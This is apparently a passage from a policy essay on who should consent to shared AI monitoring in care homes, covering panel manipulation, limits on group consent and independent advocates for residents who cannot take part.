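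Institutions can also use a panel to make their own decisions look like the group's. A trust that chooses the members, writes the agenda and publishes only the favourable comments will probably get the answer it wants. Even an honest organiser affects the result by deciding whom to invite. In the commission's call for evidence, for example, 77% of patients and members of the public thought the current rules were somewhat or too loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought they were somewhat or too restrictive. A deployer that wants people to trust its panel should let an outside body recruit the members, publish the minority's objections and give written reasons for rejecting any advice.

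These objections apply mostly when a group consents to AI, since a council, like a school district, needs less authority to refuse it than to accept it. If eight articulate residents agree to send everyone's clips to the vendor, they give away something that belongs to other people. Representatives should therefore have wide power to refuse or limit a shared system, but much less power to permit one.

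Residents who can't take part still need someone to find out what they think. American nursing homes must already give the state's long-term care ombudsman and the agencies that protect disabled people's rights immediate access to any resident, but this access doesn't include a say in what the home buys. English law provides independent advocates for some people who lack capacity and have no suitable family or friends, mainly for decisions about serious medical treatment and long-term moves. A decision to put a camera in the lounge probably wouldn't qualify.

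A home could be required to bring in such an advocate before it installs any shared monitoring system. The advocate would show the device to residents who can't follow a meeting, watch how they react, talk to the carers who know them and report to the council before it votes. One advocate could cover several homes, much as one can serve several wards in research. The home shouldn't choose the advocate or be able to dismiss her, even if it pays part of the cost.

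The advocate shouldn't be able to consent for the residents, because they didn't choose her. But she should be able to delay the camera until the home answers her objections, and to insist on a place where residents can sit without being filmed.
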